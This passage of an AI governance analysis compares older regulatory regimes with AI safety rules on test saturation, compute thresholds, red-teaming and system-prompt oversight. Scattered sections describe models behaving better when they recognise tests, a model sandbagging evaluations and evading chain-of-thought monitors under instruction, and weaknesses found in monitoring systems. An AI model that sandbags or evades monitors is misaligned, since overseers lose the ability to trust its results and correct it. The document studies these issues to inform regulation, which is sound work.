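A 1986 review found that New Zealand's building rules were costly and inefficient and left builders little room to use cheaper alternatives. The Building Act of 1991 replaced them with a code that stated what a building should achieve and left the method to the builder. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) traces the problems that followed to the arrangements for judging whether buildings met the code.

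Local authorities or private certifiers could approve a building, and local authorities had to accept private certificates. The Act did not require inspections during construction. A new national body, the Building Industry Authority, was supposed to approve certifiers and describe acceptable solutions, but it had no approved method for checking that a building kept water out. The code contained little detail about moisture from outside.

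Builders began using new cladding systems, including panels and synthetic stucco, that looked like solid walls. Neither the certifiers nor the local authorities were competent to judge them. Developers could build in a district with lenient officials, or choose between the local authority and a private certifier. May calls the result "a race to the bottom".

Water that got behind the cladding could rot a house's timber frame for years before anyone saw damage. The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002. Estimates of its size then kept growing:

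- May reports figures of up to 18,000 homes, along with numerous multi-unit buildings.
- In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm working for the government, estimated about 42,000 homes, with a range from 22,000 to 89,000.
- The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* uses the upper end, "up to nearly 90,000" buildings.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) repeats PricewaterhouseCoopers' estimate of the cost, NZ$11.3 billion. Eighteen years after the Act, the highest credible estimate of the number of failed homes was still four times the lowest, although all the homes were in plain sight.

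By the time owners looked for compensation, many of those responsible could not pay. Several large building firms in Auckland went into receivership because of the expected cost of repairs. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance, and owners sued their local councils instead. A chapter in the Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that insurers and the courts had limited ability to identify and price the main causes of leaks. Without that knowledge, insurers could not charge more for dangerous designs.

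May argues that New Zealand's leaks became a crisis because people responded slowly, not because of outcome standards as such. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive, but people there responded faster. Vancouver suspended the use of the cladding until Canada updated its code, and American code writers revised their requirements. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules but would have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

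This is plausible but hard to prove, and Vancouver's leaking apartment blocks also cost their owners huge amounts of money. New Zealand's official inquiries agreed with May that the basic approach was sound. In 2004 New Zealand adopted a new system, which *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based.

### The sulphur dioxide programme

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations causes acid rain. Under American rules from the 1970s, compliance depended largely on the concentration of the gas in the air near a plant, and some companies reduced it by building taller chimneys. The air nearby became cleaner, but the gas travelled further and fell as acid rain elsewhere.

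In 1990 Congress instead limited the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit. The EPA gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton, and at the end of each year the plant had to surrender one for every ton it had emitted. A plant could install equipment to clean its exhaust, burn coal with less sulphur, run less often or buy allowances from another plant. The programme covered the largest polluters from 1995 and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel power stations from 2000.

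The plants had to measure their own emissions with instruments in the chimney that recorded the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gave the weight emitted each hour. Plants sent the records to the EPA every quarter, and the EPA published them. Operators had to calibrate the instruments daily and check them regularly against a separate reference method. If an instrument failed, the operator had to fill the gap in the data with an estimate that became less favourable as outages grew longer or more frequent, so a company gained nothing by switching an instrument off.

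For each excess ton, a plant without enough allowances paid a $2,000 penalty, adjusted for inflation, and lost an allowance for the next year. Complying was far cheaper, because an allowance cost less than $200 for most of the 1990s.

In 1995, the EPA reported that all 445 generating units in the programme had complied. They emitted 5.3 million tons, while their allowances permitted 8.7 million. Emissions from all the power stations the law eventually covered fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.2 million in 2000. By 2010 they were a little over 5 million, below the final cap of 8.95 million.

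Emissions fell partly for reasons other than monitoring. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to transport low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, so many plants could cut their emissions at little cost. Other air pollution rules contributed to the later reductions. If compliance had been as inconvenient as it was for Volkswagen, more companies might have tried to evade the monitors. But an instrument that ran in the chimney all year would have been harder to cheat than a 20-minute test on a day the company knew about.

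### Why some of these standards worked better

| Case | What someone measured | How long the failure stayed hidden | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck engines | An engine in a 20-minute laboratory run | About nine years | Manufacturers, with some EPA tests |
| Volkswagen | A car on laboratory rollers | Nearly seven years | Volkswagen, until outsiders tested its cars |
| New Zealand homes | Often only the design and paperwork | About ten years | Certifiers or local officials |
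| Sulphur dioxide | Gas in the chimney, every hour | No comparable failure found | Power companies, under EPA rules |
| European road tests | Exhaust on public roads | Too recent to compare | Manufacturers, with official checks |

The successful standard measured the outcome where it occurred. The truck and car tests measured the engines' exhaust, but under conditions that did not represent normal driving, and New Zealand's certifiers often had no measurements.

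The failures stayed hidden for different reasons. An engine emits excess NOx within minutes of reaching the highway, so the EPA could have found the problem in an afternoon of road testing, but it took years because hardly anyone looked. A rotting house frame shows little damage until much later, so New Zealand needed someone to check the walls during construction. When a failure is slow to appear, measuring the outcome more often does not help much, and the regulator has to examine how people work.

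Whether a company controls the evidence matters less than whether someone else checks it. American power companies owned and ran their monitors, just as Volkswagen ran its own tests, but the EPA could detect a badly calibrated monitor, and a missing record made a plant look worse. New Zealand's building developers could choose who judged their work, and nobody checked the judges closely. The Illinois audit of AI developers has part of the same weakness, because the developer picks the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year.

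These cases are better evidence of how outcome standards fail than of how often they fail, because a regulator that never discovers cheating will count its standard as a success.

### A diesel engine and a model that recognises a test

An AI model that behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested resembles a Volkswagen diesel in an emissions test. In both cases, the result is accurate only under test conditions, and repeating the test gives the same misleading measurement. But the remedies that worked for engines depend on features that AI models lack.

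Engineers wrote the software that diesel cars used to cheat on emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible, and the company could be punished for installing it. A ban on defeat devices would be hard to apply to an AI developer whose model had learned to cheat on tests during training, because nobody installed the behavior and investigators cannot yet read a model's weights as they would read software code.

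The software in a Volkswagen responded to a fairly simple pattern of driving. Researchers got around it by driving normally, because it could not detect the instruments attached to the exhaust pipe. A language model can respond to almost anything in the text it receives, including an unrealistic name or a task that seems too convenient. If a regulator disguised its tests as ordinary use, the disguise might work on one model but not the next.

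The most important difference is that investigators could measure the cars' true emissions on the road. NOx is the same gas on a highway as in a laboratory, and one drive produces enough of it to measure. A developer could do something similar for some kinds of AI misbehaviour by checking records of ordinary use for secret rule-breaking, and its findings would apply to every copy of the model. But those records would not reveal whether a model will one day help someone cause an epidemic. That outcome is more like the rot in New Zealand's walls, except that a single failure could be catastrophic.

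The Volkswagen comparison fits best when a developer deliberately trains a model to do badly on a known test, such as the trial of novices planning a biological attack. The engineers' instructions and training data would be evidence of that choice. A regulator could also catch the company the way the West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen, by testing the same ability in conditions the company had not prepared for.

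## How quickly do required AI safety methods go out of date?

Several well-known AI tests stopped being useful for measuring the strongest models within about three to eighteen months of the tests' release. Governments often take longer than that to revise a rule. A law that names a test may therefore require developers to keep running it after the results have lost most of their value.

### How long METR's tasks lasted

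To estimate a model's time horizon, METR usually pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the model. Most of the tasks behind its first estimates, published in March 2025, took those people eight hours or less. In a February 2026 progress report, METR wrote that models were advancing so rapidly that it had to build much longer tasks.

METR released an enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its measurements. It also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

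METR's measurements had already become less reliable near the limit of its tasks. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those for older models less. It warned that as models approached that limit, the results depended more on researchers' choices of analysis.

METR could not solve this by quickly writing harder tasks, because skilled people have to be timed on each one, and a task of more than 16 hours takes a person several days. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, adds that most work of that length is not fully self-contained, which makes it hard to turn into a test. Even with finished tasks, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, partly because reviewers check the attempts for cheating.

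METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November, 28 weeks after the notice. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave models more room to improve, but people have to mark them, which is slow. In METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

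The length of task that the strongest models can complete has doubled about every four months. If that continued for three years, it would double nine times, growing 512-fold. A legislature that wanted a test to still challenge the strongest model in three years would then need tasks of about 8,200 hours, assuming today's strongest model can complete 16-hour tasks. Each would take a person about four years of full-time work, so nobody could finish timing a person on one within the three years.

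### Benchmarks that filled up or broke

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98 percent.) Fourteen months after the launch, Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the strongest models.

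These two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected set lasted about three months. If a law had required the July 2025 version, developers would have had to keep using the faulty problems.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, lasted about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after paying people to check the problems, and announced in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems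 make up 16 percent of the full set of 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass a problem because it had already seen the answer.

These benchmarks measure capability, so they can only partly stand in for safety tests. A saturated capability test still shows that a model has the ability. In the biological example, if every new model exceeded the score rule's limit, the rule would still stop them all, but the regulator could no longer distinguish a model just past the limit from one far beyond it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A regulator could take this as a reason to require strict safeguards, but it couldn't use ExploitBench to tell whether Astra's successor was more dangerous.

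Outdated tests of behaviour can be more worrying than saturated capability tests. A saturated capability test tends to make a regulator more cautious, but an outdated behaviour test tends to make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a law required a model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous questions. Developers could train on similar questions while attackers found new ways to ask them, so the pass rate would stay high as the protection got worse.

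### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. Developers search this text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's *monitorability*, roughly how well people can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The system card, a longer safety document, calls the decrease "substantial", as The Stack noted. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes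 evade the monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, though weaker detection could explain part of the fall.

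One possible cause is a change in the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new process to do part of its reasoning outside natural language, where people cannot easily read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that press coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique.

Researchers also measure the longest tasks that a model can do without writing its reasoning down, since a model that can do longer tasks this way could plan more without anyone seeing. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same group, estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because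 Astra came close to saturating these tests too.

The decline continued with a later model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI safety documents, expects the method to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

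If a 2025 law had required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, OpenAI would be complying more thoroughly now than it did then. It monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. But each hour of monitoring probably reveals less than it used to. A test standard requiring monitors to catch a set share of staged sabotage attempts would have exposed the decline, as long as someone kept devising new attempts.

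### Why red-teaming has lasted longer

Red-teaming has kept more of its value because testers can invent new attacks for each new model. Old attacks remain useful too. OpenAI tests new models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that it had found earlier, then runs new rounds of automated red-teaming. With the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI noticed that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

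Old attacks remain useful because a weakness can return when a developer trains a new model, but a model that resists them all may still fail against a new attack. A legal duty to carry out red-teaming therefore goes out of date more slowly than a duty to run a fixed list of attacks. This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to keep rules on testing abstract. However, an abstract duty is harder to enforce, because a developer can satisfy its wording with weak attacks.

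### Computing power as a legal proxy

A proxy that a law uses to decide which companies must comply can also go out of date. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call it "governance misspecification" when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. New technology often causes this.

Their clearest example is American controls on exporting supercomputers, which other countries might have used to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, finally to 85,000 million.

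By then the limit had risen 436-fold in nine years, but it no longer served its purpose. Since the late 1990s, buyers had been able to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine had stopped mattering much. The government still kept limits of this kind until 2006. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the controls were badly misspecified.

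Today's AI laws use the amount of computing used to train a model to determine which developers have duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while the American state laws set the threshold at 10^26. This measure is convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts. Winter and Bullock think the 2023 executive order, which used the same kind of threshold, almost certainly needed such a proxy.

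But they expect compute thresholds to become both too broad and too narrow. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

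Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. If a dangerous ability requires 10^26 operations when a law takes effect, it will require 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A company could then train a model with that ability using an eighth of the threshold and have no duties under the state laws. A developer counts as a large frontier developer only if its revenue is above $500 million. This condition keeps the heaviest duties from spreading to many small companies, but it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous.

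Some critics think training compute was a poor proxy from the start. Frazier and Reddie (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, argue that small models can cause harm when people use them in sensitive settings. Biology is an example. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. California's law has only the higher threshold. A developer could therefore train a DNA model with a hundred times as much compute as the order's biological threshold without being covered by the law.

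Winter and Bullock recommend that legislatures state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and let agencies update the proxy quickly. They admit that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can make the change. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, though the European Parliament and the member states can object.

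### How long governments take to change a rule

A determined agency can revise a rule within about a year. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, modified two of them to comply and kept selling there. In October 2023 the department announced a rule that covered the modified chips, and it skipped the usual 30-day wait so that the rule took effect in less than a week. This still gave Nvidia a year to sell chips that the original rule was meant to stop. Revisions normally take longer because American agencies have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finishing it.

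European technical standards have taken much longer still. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The lack of standards was one of the main reasons for the 2026 Omnibus amendment, which postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. High-risk systems include software for hiring or for medical devices, so the postponement does not affect the duties on frontier developers. But it suggests how long Europe might take to agree on a detailed standard for testing frontier models.

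The Code of Practice took about nine months to write. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of such codes as appropriate but sets no date for them. The Code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations partly makes up for this.

Where a rule does name a test, a simple calculation gives the share of the time in which the rule is useful. Suppose a test is informative for *L* months, the regulator revises the rule every *R* months, and each new test takes effect *D* months after the regulator chooses it. The test is then useful for

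(*L* − *D*) / *R*

of the time, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If the test is informative for 12 months, takes effect at once and stays in the rule for 36 months, the rule has force for a third of the time. Any delay at the start makes this worse.

| Months from choosing the test to its taking effect | Revision every 12 months | Revision every 24 months | Revision every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
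| 0 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 17% | 8% | 6% |

A regulator that revises its rule every year but takes ten months for each revision does no better than one that revises every three years and takes six months. If the test stays useful for only three months, like the corrected FrontierMath set, either regulator would require it only after it had stopped being useful. This calculation is simplified, because a test usually loses its value gradually, and a saturated capability test still shows that a model has the ability.

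### Requirements that age slowly

Some method requirements, such as a duty to keep logs of a model's actions, depend much less on what the latest model can do. Investigators can read old logs with new tools and look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of when the developer made the logs. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR could count the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged only because a record survived. Logs of written reasoning may become less informative as monitorability falls, but a record that a model opened a file or contacted another computer remains just as useful.

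Logs of ordinary work can also provide measurements that do not saturate as a fixed test does, because the tasks change with the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. OpenAI believes the law should require developers to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research.

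In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers records of this kind to benchmarks. He points out that benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, and that OpenAI's figures for real work improved much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI estimates the success rates itself, and part of any rise could come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

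Incident-reporting rules go out of date slowly because they concern events. A death or a theft of model weights is as serious with a new model as with an old one, and the reporting deadline does not depend on any test. The legal definitions of an incident can still become outdated if a new kind of accident falls outside them.

Requiring access for outside testers stays useful because the testers can change their questions. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw training and computing data, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible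 range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published, partly because it included the unreleased models. METR could also discount weak evidence, such as informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A list of tests written into law in 2025 would probably have omitted this question, but a right of access would have let the testers pursue it.

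METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Mother Jones points out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that companies still decide what access such groups get.

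A legislature could decide who gets access and who may redact the findings, and it would not have to rewrite those terms for each new model. But it would have to define access broadly. If a 2025 law had entitled testers to read a model's written reasoning but not the logs of its actions, the law would already be less useful for Astra than for earlier models.

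## When do method requirements reduce risk, and when are they only paperwork?

American law made oil tankers safer by requiring shipowners to build them a certain way. It also required oil companies to write plans for cleaning up spills, but when a well blew out in 2010, those plans were close to useless. AI safety testing resembles both, because it finds real dangers, but a developer can also do it so superficially that it finds very little.

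### Double hulls on oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers to have double hulls and set a deadline for older ships. According to a committee report from the National Academies Press, the Act would bar single-hull vessels of 5,000 gross tons or more from American waters after 2010, except those that already had a double bottom or double sides.

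A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea, so anything that pierces the hull can open a cargo tank. A double hull adds a second layer inside the first, separated by a gap that carries no oil. If a rock breaks only the outer layer, seawater enters the gap and the oil stays on board. This has happened in a number of accidents, according to the *Double Hull Tanker Review* by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council in the part of Alaska where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The review also notes that a double hull reduces how much oil escapes in an accident but doesn't prevent the accident.

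Inspectors can check for an oil tanker's second hull by comparing the ship with its drawings and climbing into the gap between the hulls. The owner cannot install one for the inspection and remove it afterwards. The steel can rust, so inspectors have to return, but each time they examine the barrier that would hold back the oil.

Researchers estimated the effect of double hulls using US Coast Guard investigations of individual accidents between 2001 and 2008. On average, a double hull reduced spill size by 62 percent in tanker ship accidents and by 20 percent in tank barge accidents. Double-hulled ships also tended to be newer, so better equipment or maintenance could explain some of the difference. But the double hull probably accounts for much of it, because the physical explanation is simple.

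The rule's effect on how much oil was spilled overall is harder to work out. Spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, when many single-hull tankers were still in use. The committee's report for the National Academies Press attributes the decline to several changes, including greater awareness among shipowners.

Even the double-hull rule left some room for ineffective compliance. The committee assessed 27 tankers built or under contract, and the National Academies Press volume stresses that tank layout strongly affects how much oil a ship loses. Some double-hulled ships had no lengthwise wall dividing their cargo tanks, so a single hole could drain a tank that stretched across the ship. In some accidents, these ships would spill more oil than a better design would.

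### Spill-response plans in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had each submitted a spill-response plan when applying for permission to drill in deep water. Each plan was more than 500 pages long, and the federal Minerals Management Service approved all five, the Press Herald reported.

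A congressional subcommittee compared the five plans that June. Its chairman, Ed Markey, said in his opening statement that their covers were different colours but 90 percent of their content was identical. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which had not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years. Three listed a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005. One small Texas subcontractor had written all five, according to *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

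ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the hearing that the similarity between the plans was not surprising, according to the campaign blog Oil Watchdog (2010). That was reasonable, because companies that rely on the same clean-up contractors will write similar plans, and a safeguard can work even when every company uses the same one, as double hulls do. The mention of walruses was more damning because it suggested that nobody had thought about the Gulf in particular.

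This was mainly ineffective compliance, since the rule required each company to have an approved plan and each had one. Some of the plans' contents came closer to a false record. The companies stated that they could handle spills of 150,000 to 250,000 barrels a day, according to The Washington Spectator's *Two Congressmen One Chair*. BP's figure of 250,000 was about four times the highest estimate of the leak at the time, yet BP could not contain it. But federal rules let companies calculate how much oil they could recover using 20 percent of their pumps' rated speed, so a company could reach an absurdly high figure by following the instructions.

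An official could have discovered the scientist's death with one phone call. Finding out whether a company could collect that much oil at sea would have required a huge exercise, and the regulator approved the plans without that evidence. Ten days after the hearing, Markey introduced a bill to make the companies update their plans. Ed Markey's office (2010) said in its announcement that the companies had admitted the existing plans were an embarrassment.

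### What companies have called red-teaming

A law that requires AI red-teaming requires something less definite than a second hull on a ship. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) later examined what people meant by the term, reviewing 104 research papers and six exercises that had become public. Five of the exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

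Effort varied widely. In two of the six exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Members of the public whom developers hired online or recruited at an event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept producing whichever harmful output was easiest, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour for only three of the exercises.

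All six exercises would have complied with a law that simply required red-teaming. Each one also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed, which is good evidence that red-teaming can work. Feffer and colleagues concluded that it is useful, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

Their cases are from the early years of chatbots, but the basic disagreements continued. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, acknowledges many open questions about how to conduct the tests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers focus too narrowly on technical faults in models. In the biological example, such testers might check whether a filter blocks questions about viruses but not whether anyone at the company would notice a customer who kept trying.

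### How much time and access outside testers get

Outside testers could make it harder for a developer to run a required test badly, if the developer gives them enough time. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the single week that testers had for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects similar examples from developers' and testers' own reports.

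| Model | Outside tester | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About one week, for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than one week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

Testers who have only a week can run their existing tests, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so a reassuring result is even weaker evidence than usual.

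By July 2026, some testers had only days to test a model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several groups often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers can often only type questions and read answers, with no access to the model's internal workings.

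In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this exercise as the first assessment of its kind.

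The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was more constrained. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because its definition of a critical incident is too narrow.

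Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the visit was originally planned to last two days. The researchers received a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after noticing gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had, but said that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected what they chose to write and redact.

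Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that returning evaluators control their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

### What developers report about their tests

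Developers publish many test results but much less about how they got them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also lost points.

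Smaller developers have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models. More than 90 described the model's design, but only about 65 included a safety evaluation, and many of those evaluations were superficial.

A report can also mislead when all its figures are correct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, warns about developers that publish results only for models with their safeguards on. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses. The model might score 5 percent with the filter and 80 percent without it. A reader who sees only the 5 percent will not know what an attacker could get by defeating the filter.

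Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a test changed what the developer did. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led a company to withhold its model. The companies proposed or made other changes, often without enough detail for anyone to judge whether these worked.

There is more recent evidence that tests can affect the terms on which companies release models. Wan and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. OpenAI changed which requests its GPT-6.2 models refuse after it noticed weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Regulators will have more information under the EU Code, which requires companies to justify their releases, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

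### Rules about a model's written instructions

Developers steer chatbots partly with a *system prompt*, instructions in ordinary language that take priority over what the user types. It might tell the model not to help users make weapons. Regulators like system prompts because anyone can read them. Under a July 2025 US executive order, companies that sell language models to federal agencies can disclose the system prompt as evidence that a model is ideologically neutral. The EU Code makes the prompt part of a specification that developers give to evaluators.

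Models do not always follow their instructions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. In some experiments, safety instructions made unsafe answers less frequent, while in others the models remained unsafe. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that models are particularly unreliable at following system prompts over several turns.

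Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a regulator who approves the wording of a prompt certifies what the developer intended without learning how the model behaves. For example, a developer could disclose a prompt that forbids all help with dangerous viruses, and a novice could still get help by disguising the question. The developer would have complied, but ineffectively. If it disclosed a different prompt from the one it used, it would be creating a false record.

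The American guidance does little to close this gap. A December 2025 memorandum mentions system prompts in its advice on training, company controls and changes by other firms, but not in its advice on evaluating models. The EU Code is stronger because evaluators receive the system prompt when they test the model. But it doesn't require a log of changes to the prompt, or a new test when the developer rewrites it.

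System prompts affect behaviour, sometimes dramatically. In 2025 an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make false claims about a "white genocide". xAI identified the change and reversed it. For Neumann and colleagues, the real value of documenting prompts is that the records can show investigators who changed an instruction, when and why.

### What a weak requirement can still achieve

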